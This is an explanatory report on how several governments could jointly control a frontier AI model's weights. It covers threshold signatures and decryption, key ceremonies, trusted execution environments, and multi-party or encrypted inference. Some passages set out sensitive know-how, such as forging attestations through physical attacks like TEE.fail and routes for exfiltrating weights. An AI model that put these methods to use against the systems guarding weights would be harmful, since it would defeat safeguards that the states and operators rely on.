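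The theory is not fully settled. According to Das, Ren and Yang (2025), in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH*, many practical schemes are proven secure only against attackers who decide in advance which key-holders to corrupt. A real intelligence agency would choose its targets as it went along. The paper presents two ElGamal-type schemes that withstand such attackers and are about as efficient as the older ones. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that even the definitions of security vary. They constructed an artificial scheme that satisfies one definition even though a hidden group, one member short of the quorum, can decrypt everything. That definition assumes the attacker cannot see the key-holders' partial answers, which a real attacker often would.

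Another option is to collect separate signatures, as in the earlier example of a 30-day deployment. This needs no joint key generation and leaves a record of who agreed, but every machine needs an update when the membership changes. A threshold signature looks like one ordinary signature under one public key, so the machine can't determine which six founders made it.

Separate signatures can't replace threshold decryption. They only authorize a machine to proceed, and if that machine already holds the decryption key, its owner can alter the software to skip the signature count.

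### FROST, step by step

FROST is a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies it in enough detail for a programmer to build. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, but the steps are the same when written with powers of g. Founder i holds the share sᵢ, and the public key is P = g^s. A coordinator passes messages between the signers.

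1. In the first round, each signer picks two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, for one use only. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message m and the list of all the D and E values. Each signer checks that its own values are on the list.
3. Each signer computes a binding factor ρᵢ for every participant by hashing the public key, the message, the whole list and that participant's number. It then computes R, the product of all the terms Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ, and a challenge c, which is a hash of R, P and m.
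4. To complete the second round, each signer sends back zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ and deletes dᵢ and eᵢ.
5. The coordinator adds the zᵢ to get z. The signature is the pair (R, z), and anyone can verify it by checking that g^z = R · P^c.

The check succeeds because the weighted shares λᵢsᵢ add up to s, although no machine computes s. The random numbers mask each signer's share, but if a signer used the same pair repeatedly, the others could collect enough equations to solve for its share. The binding factor ties each contribution to one message and one group of signers, which blocks a forgery attack that worked against earlier Schnorr threshold schemes.

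One bad zᵢ makes the signature invalid. The coordinator can identify who sent it by checking each zᵢ against the public counterpart of that signer's share, then try again with another founder. The surrounding software also has to detect when a signer doesn't answer. The coordinator cannot forge anything, but it chooses who signs and can stall, so the host state shouldn't be the only party able to act as coordinator.

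Computing a signature takes almost no time compared with how long the founders will need to decide whether to sign. In 2023 benchmarks using a large curve called Ed448, a signer in a 7-of-10 group needed about 0.5 milliseconds for the first round and 2.4 milliseconds for the second, and the coordinator needed 2.9 milliseconds to finish. In a 67-of-100 group, the second round took 21 milliseconds. Threshold versions of ECDSA, another common signature, need more preparation. Near One (2026), a blockchain developer, tested two that tolerate six malicious participants. One needed seven participants and about 1.4 seconds of advance work, and the other needed 13 participants and 66 milliseconds. Both then signed in under 0.3 milliseconds.

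### Threshold standards in late 2026

RFC 9591 is not an official internet standard, and it does not cover joint key generation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began collecting threshold schemes more systematically in January 2026, when it issued a call for submissions. Teams first present previews and later submit full packages with specifications, code and test results. NIST lists 60 previews, including one of FROST, from three rounds that ended in October. The full packages were originally due that month (Brandao 2026, *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*), but NIST has not yet set new deadlines. Public analysis and a report that may contain recommendations will follow the submissions (Brandao and Peralta 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*), so a NIST threshold standard is still some way off.

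Many previews cover post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers that could break today's elliptic-curve schemes. Three (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS) describe threshold versions of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme. Others cover Falcon, hash-based signatures and several kinds of threshold decryption.

ML-DSA signing is harder to split than Schnorr signing. Its secret numbers must stay small, and Shamir's weights turn small numbers into large ones. The signer must also discard any signing attempt that would leak information about the key, which is awkward when six governments make the attempt jointly. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* describes Mithril as using secret sharing with short shares. One general way to keep shares short is to write the key as a sum of small pieces and give each piece to several founders. A 6-of-9 rule needs 126 pieces,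 each held by a different set of four founders. Any six founders then have all the pieces between them, while any five lack the piece held by the other four. The number of pieces grows quickly as members join.

### Key ceremonies

The internet's domain name system, which translates names into network addresses, has had a root key under shared control since 2010. Verification of everything below the root starts from this key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the private key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites in California and Virginia. Staff normally use it four times a year in a scripted ceremony that anyone can watch online. At least three of the site's seven volunteer "crypto officers" must help unlock the device. Another seven volunteers hold parts of what ICANN needs to restore a backup, and any five of them are enough.

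The volunteers hold cards that activate a device containing the whole root key, rather than shares of the key, so the arrangement depends on the device and the building as well as the people. It might fail if the host government seized the site and spent months attacking the hardware. The founders could still borrow the procedure: a script published beforehand, witnesses at every step, and a check that the software being used has the expected hash.

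In February 2020, a safe would not open, which delayed the ceremony several days while a locksmith drilled it. In April, the pandemic kept officers from traveling, so some of them mailed their physical keys to ICANN staff and watched by video. The staff also signed nine months of material instead of the usual three. That was sensible for keeping the internet running, but if the founders signed nine months of operating licenses in an emergency, they would have no veto over those chips during that time.

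### What the signers saw at Bybit

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer with their own keys. The thieves compromised a developer's computer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software, and changed the code behind Safe's website, without stealing any of the signers' keys. The signers, who included Bybit's chief executive, saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the data they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet, and the thieves then emptied it.

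Every signature was genuine, so requiring more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same website. Threshold signatures would not have helped either. Connolly and colleagues leave each application to decide which messages a signer should accept.

The nine-founder project could fail in the same way. Suppose the host state's company supplies the approval software for all nine capitals. The software could display a 30-day license for the checkpoint that the founders evaluated, while the message they sign contains the hash of a different one. Each founder needs software written by its own people that reconstructs the message from facts the founder has checked and rejects anything that differs. Each founder also needs to compute the checkpoint's hash itself, since it can't rely on a hash copied from the host's website. The Bybit signers unknowingly approved a change to the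 rules, so it also makes sense to require a separate key and a slower procedure for rule changes.

### Keys that have to last for decades

Chips and encrypted files can outlive the mathematics that protects them, and in 2026 AI systems began finding flaws in that mathematics. HAWK was a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the remaining contenders. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a much better attack. The model found an unexploited symmetry in the lattice, or grid of points, on which HAWK depends. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps,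 a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public disclosure, according to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). NIST's threshold previews include a threshold version of HAWK, dated September 19.

In November, Anthropic released results about the kind of lattices behind ML-DSA and the encryption standard ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the new method is no practical threat to either. It needs a large quantum computer and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest versions. The worry is that someone will improve it. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users to prepare for a new key size or algorithm but change nothing for now, because a rushed switch is riskier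 than the attack.

The December news is more urgent for the founders. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice results and pose no immediate threat to the public. Even so, both companies are bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum methods to the first half of 2027. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. That would include every version of FROST in RFC 9591.

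No quorum protects against this kind of break, because anyone who can compute the private key from the public key needs no shares. Shamir's scheme itself would still be secure. If the founders used it to split the 32-byte key to the weights, the shares would stay safe as long as nobody had sent them over a link with broken encryption or published check values that depend on elliptic curves.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. For an operating license, the chip could require both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based one, whose security depends only on a good hash function. Until threshold versions mature, six founders could each supply both as separate signatures. Even at the largest standard sizes, the six pairs add up to about 330 kilobytes, which an AI chip can easily handle. Each founder should use both algorithms, because if six founders used only ML-DSA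 and three used only the hash-based scheme, breaking ML-DSA would be enough to forge a quorum. For encryption, the project can combine two random keys into the file key and protect each with a different scheme, but a fault in either scheme would then lock everyone out.

The founders also need a way to replace an algorithm after it fails. In its December 2 advisory, the US National Security Agency treats replaceability as equal in importance to strength, and tells organizations to deal with equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). A chip with an approver's public key permanently built in could be such equipment. If the chip does accept updates, a forger who has broken the old signature algorithm could sign a fraudulent replacement. The chip should therefore leave the factory with a second, hash-based key used only to authorize new algorithms,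 and the founders should keep their shares of that key offline. They should also rehearse the change. ICANN postponed its first replacement of the root key from 2017 to 2018 after data suggested that many servers weren't ready for the new one.

Replacing the algorithm may come too late to protect encrypted weights. A thief who copied the file and its encrypted key years earlier can wait until someone breaks the old algorithm, and the founders can't update the thief's copy.

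## Keeping weights encrypted until the parties release them

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they stay encrypted. To run the model in the ordinary way, the founders have to release the key to a machine on some member's territory so that it can decrypt the weights. The usual proposal is to release the key only into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner.

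### From locked file to running model

Suppose the founders have agreed to run a finished checkpoint for 30 days in an American data center. The release could go like this:

1. A machine generates a random 32-byte key and encrypts the 2-terabyte file with AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. One processor core can encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes per second, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. At that rate the job takes 2.4 minutes.
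2. The machine encrypts the 32-byte key with the founders' joint public key, stores the result next to the file and erases the original. Reading the weights now requires threshold decryption by six founders.
3. The data center starts a sealed machine with the approved software. Its hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which chips it has, which firmware they run and what the hash of the loaded software is. The statement includes a random number that the founders have just chosen, so the host can't reuse an old one. It also includes a public key whose private half exists only inside the sealed machine.
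4. Each founder checks the signatures and compares the software's hash with the version that its own experts have reviewed.
5. Six consenting founders each compute their part of the decryption, encrypt it with the sealed machine's public key and send it. The machine combines the six parts, recovers the file key and decrypts the weights. Anyone watching the network sees only encrypted messages.
6. After 30 days the software erases the key and the weights and shuts down. The hardware then destroys its own encryption keys, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe.

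The method is attractive mainly because the founders handle only 32 bytes, however large the model is. If the file grew to 20 terabytes, the first step would take 24 minutes on one core, but the shares and the founders' messages would stay the same size. Keeping the weights split or encrypted during the computation itself avoids releasing them, but the work then grows with the model.

The first step assumes that nobody copied the file before the machine encrypted it. If engineers trained the model on ordinary computers, the host state may already have a readable checkpoint. To rule that out, the training machines would themselves have to be sealed and to encrypt every checkpoint before writing it to disk.

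The founders also need to read the approved software closely, because an attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version contained a maintenance command that exported the weights, the machine would still pass every check in the fourth step, and the host could use the command immediately.

### After the release

Until the fifth step, the veto depends on encryption. The host state doesn't have the key, and the other founders can block decryption by doing nothing. After that step, the weights are readable inside a machine that the host state owns, and the veto depends on the seal around that machine and on the software's expiry date.

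A founder that changes its mind on day two therefore has to wait until day 30 for the next decision, unless the founders add an earlier one. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The founders could instead choose weekly sessions, which a 6-of-9 quorum can renew fairly reliably, so that a refusal takes effect within seven days.

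Restarting shouldn't take long either. Asad and Grunseid found that each chip accepts protected data at no more than about 10 gigabytes per second, far below its normal speed. But 16 chips loading at once could take in 2 terabytes in less than a minute, if the storage could supply data that fast.

The expiry date needs a clock that the host can't turn back. The host can always end a session early by cutting the power, but this doesn't weaken the veto, because a restarted machine no longer has the key and must request it again.

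### What "sealed" means on an AI chip

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and NVIDIA is the leading maker. A GPU needs a central processor (CPU) to form a trusted execution environment. The CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the operator never receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how a GPU joins this arrangement. It starts up only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a session key. Attestation follows, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds. Data between the driver and the GPU is encrypted and passes through a staging area in ordinary memory, which anyone who controls the computer can read. The protected mode also turns off debugging access and the performance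 counters, since either could reveal something about the work in progress.

The chip's generation matters a good deal for a large model that runs across several GPUs. In NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the eight GPUs in a server send each other unencrypted data. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts that traffic too.

Eight B200s may not have enough memory for the founders' model, which needs 2 terabytes. Asad and Grunseid give the usable memory of a B200 as 183 gigabytes, so a server with eight holds about 1.46 terabytes. The founders could spread the model over two servers, or round each weight to one byte, which would shrink the model to 1 terabyte. Rounding changes the file's hash, so they would have to approve the smaller version separately. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin generation can protect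 a whole rack at close to normal speed, but gives no measurements.

### An unlisted key-holder

The quorum's decision is only as reliable as the attestation it checks, which depends on the hardware manufacturers. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and its attestation service compares the GPU's and CPU's reports against a list of known good values. The CPU's report similarly traces back to Intel or AMD.

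Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the vendor usually also knows the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A vendor could therefore sign a report from a sealed machine that doesn't exist. The founders would check the report, find it valid, and send their six partial decryptions to an ordinary computer.

This makes the manufacturer a key-holder that the access structure doesn't list. A dishonest manufacturer can't open the weights while the founders refuse, because a false report is useless without six partial decryptions. But if the founders consent to 30 days of restricted use, it can make a permanent, readable copy.

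For the eight smaller founders the problem is worse, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American and so is half the computing power. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how a government with legal power over both the data center and the chipmaker could get the encrypted data from the first and the keys from the second. The developer acknowledges that the chipmaker part is speculative, but thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for every CPU they ship. The US government could use a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to mention the demand. It issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

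The smaller founders also can't inspect most of what they would be relying on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, had to piece together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only one component, the GPU's kernel module, is open source. It could offer only informed speculation about some parts. At a minimum, each founder should verify the reports with its own software instead of accepting the result from NVIDIA's service. The Bybit theft showed the risk of having every signer rely on the same supplier's display.

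### What the protection costs in speed

The host state could reasonably refuse sealed machines if they were very slow, but early results were encouraging. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as the GPUs processed more requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200 with a model of 8 billion weights.

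Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, give the most detailed figures for Blackwell. They used one server with an Intel CPU and eight B200s, and ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs.

| Workload | GPUs | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard software | 1 | 8 billion weights | 34–39% |
| Inference, patched software | 1 | 72 billion weights | Mostly about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
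| Inference, patched software | 4 | 229 billion weights | 1.5% |
| Inference, patched software | 8 | 229 billion weights | About 3% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 41 billion weights | 13% |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 41 billion weights | 24% |
| Training, mixture of experts | 8 | 43 billion weights | 11% |

(For inference, the slowdown is lost output per second. For training, it is the extra time per step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.)

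The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. On a single GPU, the slowdown comes from communication with the CPU, because every command takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds more than 2 milliseconds per step. Software that bundles the commands removes most of this delay. The standard software behind the 34–39% figure had a different problem. It left the GPU idle after every step while the result went back to the CPU. The patches let the GPU keep working during that transfer.

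With several GPUs, most of the remaining performance loss comes from the encrypted traffic between them, and no patch removes that loss. The 1.5% and 3% figures are for prompts of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and answers of 2,048. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%, because reading the prompt involves much more of this traffic than generating the answer.

NVIDIA tested a model of 397 billion weights on a B300 server and lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of throughput. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but only 2 of the 14 settings in its table reached it. Still, losing a few percent is a small sacrifice for a joint veto over how the model is used.

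The slowdown for training is less certain. An 11–13% slowdown would add 10 to 12 days to the founders' three-month run, which seems bearable. But that figure comes from one server, and a frontier run uses a great many. The protected mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they normally do, so data going to another server has to go through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this detour or include the time needed for startup and attestation, so it would be safer to treat 11–13% as a minimum.

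### When the attacker can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on sealed machines that requires physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and could then sign false reports. These reports let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection, so compromising the CPU was enough to defeat the check on the whole system. They also extracted secrets directly from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers.

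Earlier research estimated that equipment for this kind of work would cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, buying parts second-hand.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that the company plans no mitigation. AMD took the same position on a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. A fix is also unlikely soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the weakness with an update to existing chips. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for better hardware.

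NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal but exclude "sophisticated" ones. That distinction is hard to maintain if a hobbyist can carry out the attack for under $1,000.

The vendors' position makes sense for most of their customers, who rent machines from a cloud company and trust its guards. It doesn't suit a veto against the host state, because the guards then work for the adversary. How to design chips that resist tampering by such an attacker is still a research problem. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list it among the open challenges for every control built into AI hardware.

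Some attacks require only software. One flaw, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host read and alter protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). Vendors can often patch software flaws, but the founders would have to insist on the patched version before every release, and a patch can't protect weights that the host has already read.

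### Vouching for each chip

After TEE.fail, several projects started checking a chip's location as well as what it is. In Sakurai's scheme, the organization that runs a data center signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each CPU it owns. Before releasing a secret, a party checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certificate. A thief with a compromised server at home can still produce a convincing attestation, but the server's CPU identifier won't match any certificate. The check takes about 5 milliseconds, and the organization can revoke a certificate without waiting for the vendor.

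This works well against outsiders. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organization's own machines, and in the founders' case the host state can do that at any time. If the US signs the certificates for American data centers, those certificates don't strengthen the veto against the US.

The founders could adapt the idea by requiring six of them to sign each certificate. Inspectors from several members would watch the installation of each server. Any member could then keep an inspector on site, and six could withdraw a building's certificates if the inspector was sent home. The inspector's removal would warn the other founders, and withdrawing the certificates would stop future releases to that building but wouldn't take back weights already inside.

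There is also a case for requiring less of the seal. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that it was never a good idea to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties. In her view, the point is to make secret compliance with a disclosure order too expensive. The post adds that a physical attack inside a guarded data center is hard to hide, because people have to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and get the data out, and any of them could talk. The risk of exposure offers some protection against a host that still wants to look like a loyal member, but very little against one that no longer minds being caught.

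The founders should therefore be careful about how many sites they release the key to. Running the same work in several countries helps to catch a dishonest result, since one honest site is enough to reveal a difference, but each additional site that holds readable weights gives somebody else a chance to copy them. If the founders release the model to all of their data centers, the weights are only as safe as the worst-guarded data center.

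### How developers guard weights today

The 2024 RAND report that counted 38 routes of attack on weights also defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels gave the field a common vocabulary, but developers now largely work to standards they have written themselves. When Anthropic put its standard, ASL-3, into effect, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A veto that holds against a host state would need much stronger security.

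One of the controls is two-party authorization, under which no employee can access the weights without a second person's approval. Anthropic had argued earlier that every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model should require this, so that nobody has standing access to critical systems. It compared the idea to vaults that need two people with two keys.

This is a 2-of-n rule, but all n people work for the company, which also runs the software that counts the approvals. The rule protects the company against a single bad employee. It gives outsiders no veto over the company or over a government that can give the company orders.

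Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, copying out the founders' model under a cap of 10 megabits per second would take about 18 days instead of 27 minutes, and somebody might notice in that time. The founders could adopt this cheaply as a second line of defense, although it wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

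Commercial products already cover much of the release procedure. NVIDIA publishes a design for running frontier models on other people's computers, in which an attestation service verifies the hardware before it releases the decryption keys. The design is meant for a developer that wants to keep its weights from a customer or a cloud company, so one owner would normally decide whether to release the keys. The founders would have to change it so that a quorum decides instead.

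They would also need the host's help to set it up. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defenses for AI services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider unless the provider cooperates. The eight smaller founders are in much the same position. They have the most bargaining power before the data centers open, so the treaty should make sealed machines a condition of the first training run instead of promising to add them later.

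OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a small pilot of joint consent for outside evaluation of AI models with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. An evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights. Under the pilot's arrangement, the questions and the weights both go into an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, and the test runs only if both sides have approved the code. This is a 2-of-2 rule between institutions with different interests, which is closer to the founders' situation than two colleagues approving each other's requests. But a developer and an evaluator who both want the test to succeed have little reason to attack the machine, so a trial like this can show that the procedure works but not how well it would withstand a hostile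 host.

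## Running a model that no party holds whole

A sealed machine holds readable weights while it runs, which gives the host state time to break in. The founders could avoid this by never putting the weights together. Each founder would keep a share of every weight on its own computers, and those computers would cooperate on every step of every answer. This technique, called multi-party computation, lets parties compute on data split among them without any of them seeing all of it. A founder could withdraw its consent by switching off its servers. If the others couldn't reach a quorum without it, the model would stop, even partway through an answer, and the host state would be left with shares that look like random numbers.

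Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, needs only one computer. The host would compute with encrypted weights and get an encrypted answer, which a quorum of founders would have to decrypt. Both methods are far slower than sealed processors.

### One multiplication on split numbers

A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose two founders want to multiply a weight of 6 by an input of 7 without either of them seeing these numbers. Founder 1 holds one share of the weight, 71, and founder 2 holds the other, 35. The shares add up to 106, which counts as 6 because the founders keep only the last two digits of every result. Either share alone could belong to any weight from 0 to 99.

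The founders can add without communicating, because each adds its own shares. To multiply, they need a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split the same way beforehand.

| Number | Value | Founder 1's share | Founder 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 6 | 71 | 35 |
| Input y | 7 | 18 | 89 |
| a | 2 | 64 | 38 |
| b | 5 | 93 | 12 |
| c = ab | 10 | 47 | 63 |
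| ε = x − a | 4 | 7 | 97 |
| δ = y − b | 2 | 25 | 77 |
| Product xy | 42 | 55 | 87 |

Each founder subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. The founders then tell each other the results, so both learn that ε is 4 and δ is 2. This reveals nothing about the weight, because a was random and x − a could have been anything. They finish with a formula that Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, give for this method:

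xy = c + εb + δa + εδ

Founder 1 computes 47 + 4 × 93 + 2 × 64 + 4 × 2 = 555 and keeps 55. Founder 2 leaves out the last term, which only one of them should add, computes 63 + 4 × 12 + 2 × 38 = 187, and keeps 87. The two results add up to 142, which counts as 42, and the founders can use them as shares in the next step without revealing the product.

The same procedure works on whole matrices, but each multiplication of new numbers needs a new triple. If the founders used the same a to hide two different weights, the published values would reveal the difference between the weights. Anyone who knows a can also work out x from ε, so the founders must either trust a supplier to make the triples or generate them jointly, which takes more computation.

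Every founder has a share of every weight, so splitting the model doesn't reduce how much each one has to store. Shares in this kind of computation are commonly 8 bytes. At that size, each founder would store 8 terabytes for the trillion-weight model, four times the size of the original file.

### Why softmax costs so much

Language models also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. It computes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, usually after subtracting the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from getting too large.

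Finding the largest score requires comparing numbers. An ordinary computer does this by looking at their digits, but the digits of a share are random, so the parties need a special protocol for every comparison. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), each comparison uses up more than a kilobyte of prepared key material. Even that paper's small model makes 12,624 comparisons per input, which requires over 10 megabytes of keys for each server.

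Zhang, Zheng and Lou report that such nonlinear steps take more than 77% of the time in secure inference. BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, normally runs in under a second but can take over a minute when the parties compute on shares.

Homomorphic encryption has a similar problem because it supports only addition and multiplication. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the difficult functions with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. A wider range generally requires a higher-degree polynomial and so more multiplications, which means a few unusually large values slow the calculation for all the others. The paper reduces this slowdown by using a version of the model that spreads large values over many positions, and it adds safety margins because a new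 input may still fall outside the range.

### Who may collude, and who may cheat

Zhang, Chen and colleagues write in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) that most such protocols support at most four parties. The three- and four-party versions generally tolerate one corrupt party. If the nine founders formed three blocs to use a three-party protocol, any two blocs could rebuild the weights.

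Their own protocol allows more parties. It uses Shamir's method, described earlier for keys, in which each secret is a point on a curve. Multiplying two shared numbers doubles the degree of the curve, so more founders must take part in a multiplication than in rebuilding a secret:

| Degree of the curve | Founders who could rebuild the weights | Founders needed to run the model | Refusals that stop it |
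|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, stealing the model would take fewer founders than running it. A 6-of-9 rule needs a curve of degree 5, so direct multiplication would take eleven founders, more than the nine there are. With Beaver triples, six founders are enough because six can reveal the masked numbers. But the founders would have to make the triples with a method that stays secure even if five of the nine collude, and most protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority are for two parties.

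Gaining speed can also weaken security. Zhang, Chen and colleagues pack several numbers into one share, which made their protocol up to 2.6 times faster than an earlier one, not counting preparation. With nine founders and a curve of degree 4, packing two numbers into each share would reduce the number of colluders the protocol can withstand from four to three.

Most of this research assumes "semi-honest" parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A defecting host state wouldn't follow the protocol. According to *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, a party that refuses to send its data prevents the computation from finishing but doesn't expose anyone's secrets. This is what the founders want from a veto. Sending altered data is more dangerous, because a security proof that assumes semi-honest parties then guarantees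 neither a correct answer nor secrecy. The founders would need a protocol that is secure against active cheating, so their overhead would probably be higher than the figures below.

### From five minutes per token

PUMA, a system from 2023, ran a model of 7 billion weights among three semi-honest parties. Zhou and colleagues report that it took about five minutes per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 83 hours. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 seconds per token, which would still mean more than two days for the same answer. An ordinary service producing 50 tokens per second would need 20 seconds. If the five-minute figure grew in proportion to the number of weights, the founders' model would take nearly 12 hours per token.

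Newer systems are faster, but their tests mostly use small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) gives each of two parties a GPU and prepares key material before every run. On BERT-large, a model with roughly 340 million weights, it took about a quarter less time than Sigma, the best earlier system of its kind. SecureRouter nearly halved the average delay by sending easy questions to smaller models, without revealing which model it had chosen. It ran on two servers joined by a fast 10-gigabit link.

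The founders wouldn't have such a short link. Their shares have to be in different countries, since a host that could seize them all would have the whole model. A signal takes at least 80 milliseconds to travel from Washington to Canberra through optical fiber. If each token needed 1,000 exchanges, say ten in each of 100 layers, the founders would wait 80 seconds per token for the network alone. Faster chips wouldn't shorten that wait. Processing many requests together would let them share the same exchanges, so the founders could serve more users at once, but each user would wait just as long for an answer. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) found that delay also grew with the number of parties, even with no simulated network delay.

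### Homomorphic encryption on GPUs

Homomorphic encryption avoids these exchanges. It has improved quickly in the past year, and at least four groups have now run Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted prompt. Besides Fan and colleagues, they include Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*. *TurboFHE* also gives the times that Park and colleagues (2026) reported for a fourth system, Sylph.

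| System | Hardware | Time to process the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1 H100 | 366 seconds |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Several GPUs | 43 seconds |
| You and colleagues | 1 H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | 8 H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| You and colleagues | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | 1 GPU | 116 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Several GPUs | 20 seconds |

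Fan's and You's groups timed only the reading of a 128-token prompt, so their results aren't directly comparable with PUMA's time per generated token. *Cachemir* (2026) handles generation by storing encrypted intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. It was designed for models up to the size of Llama-3-8B.

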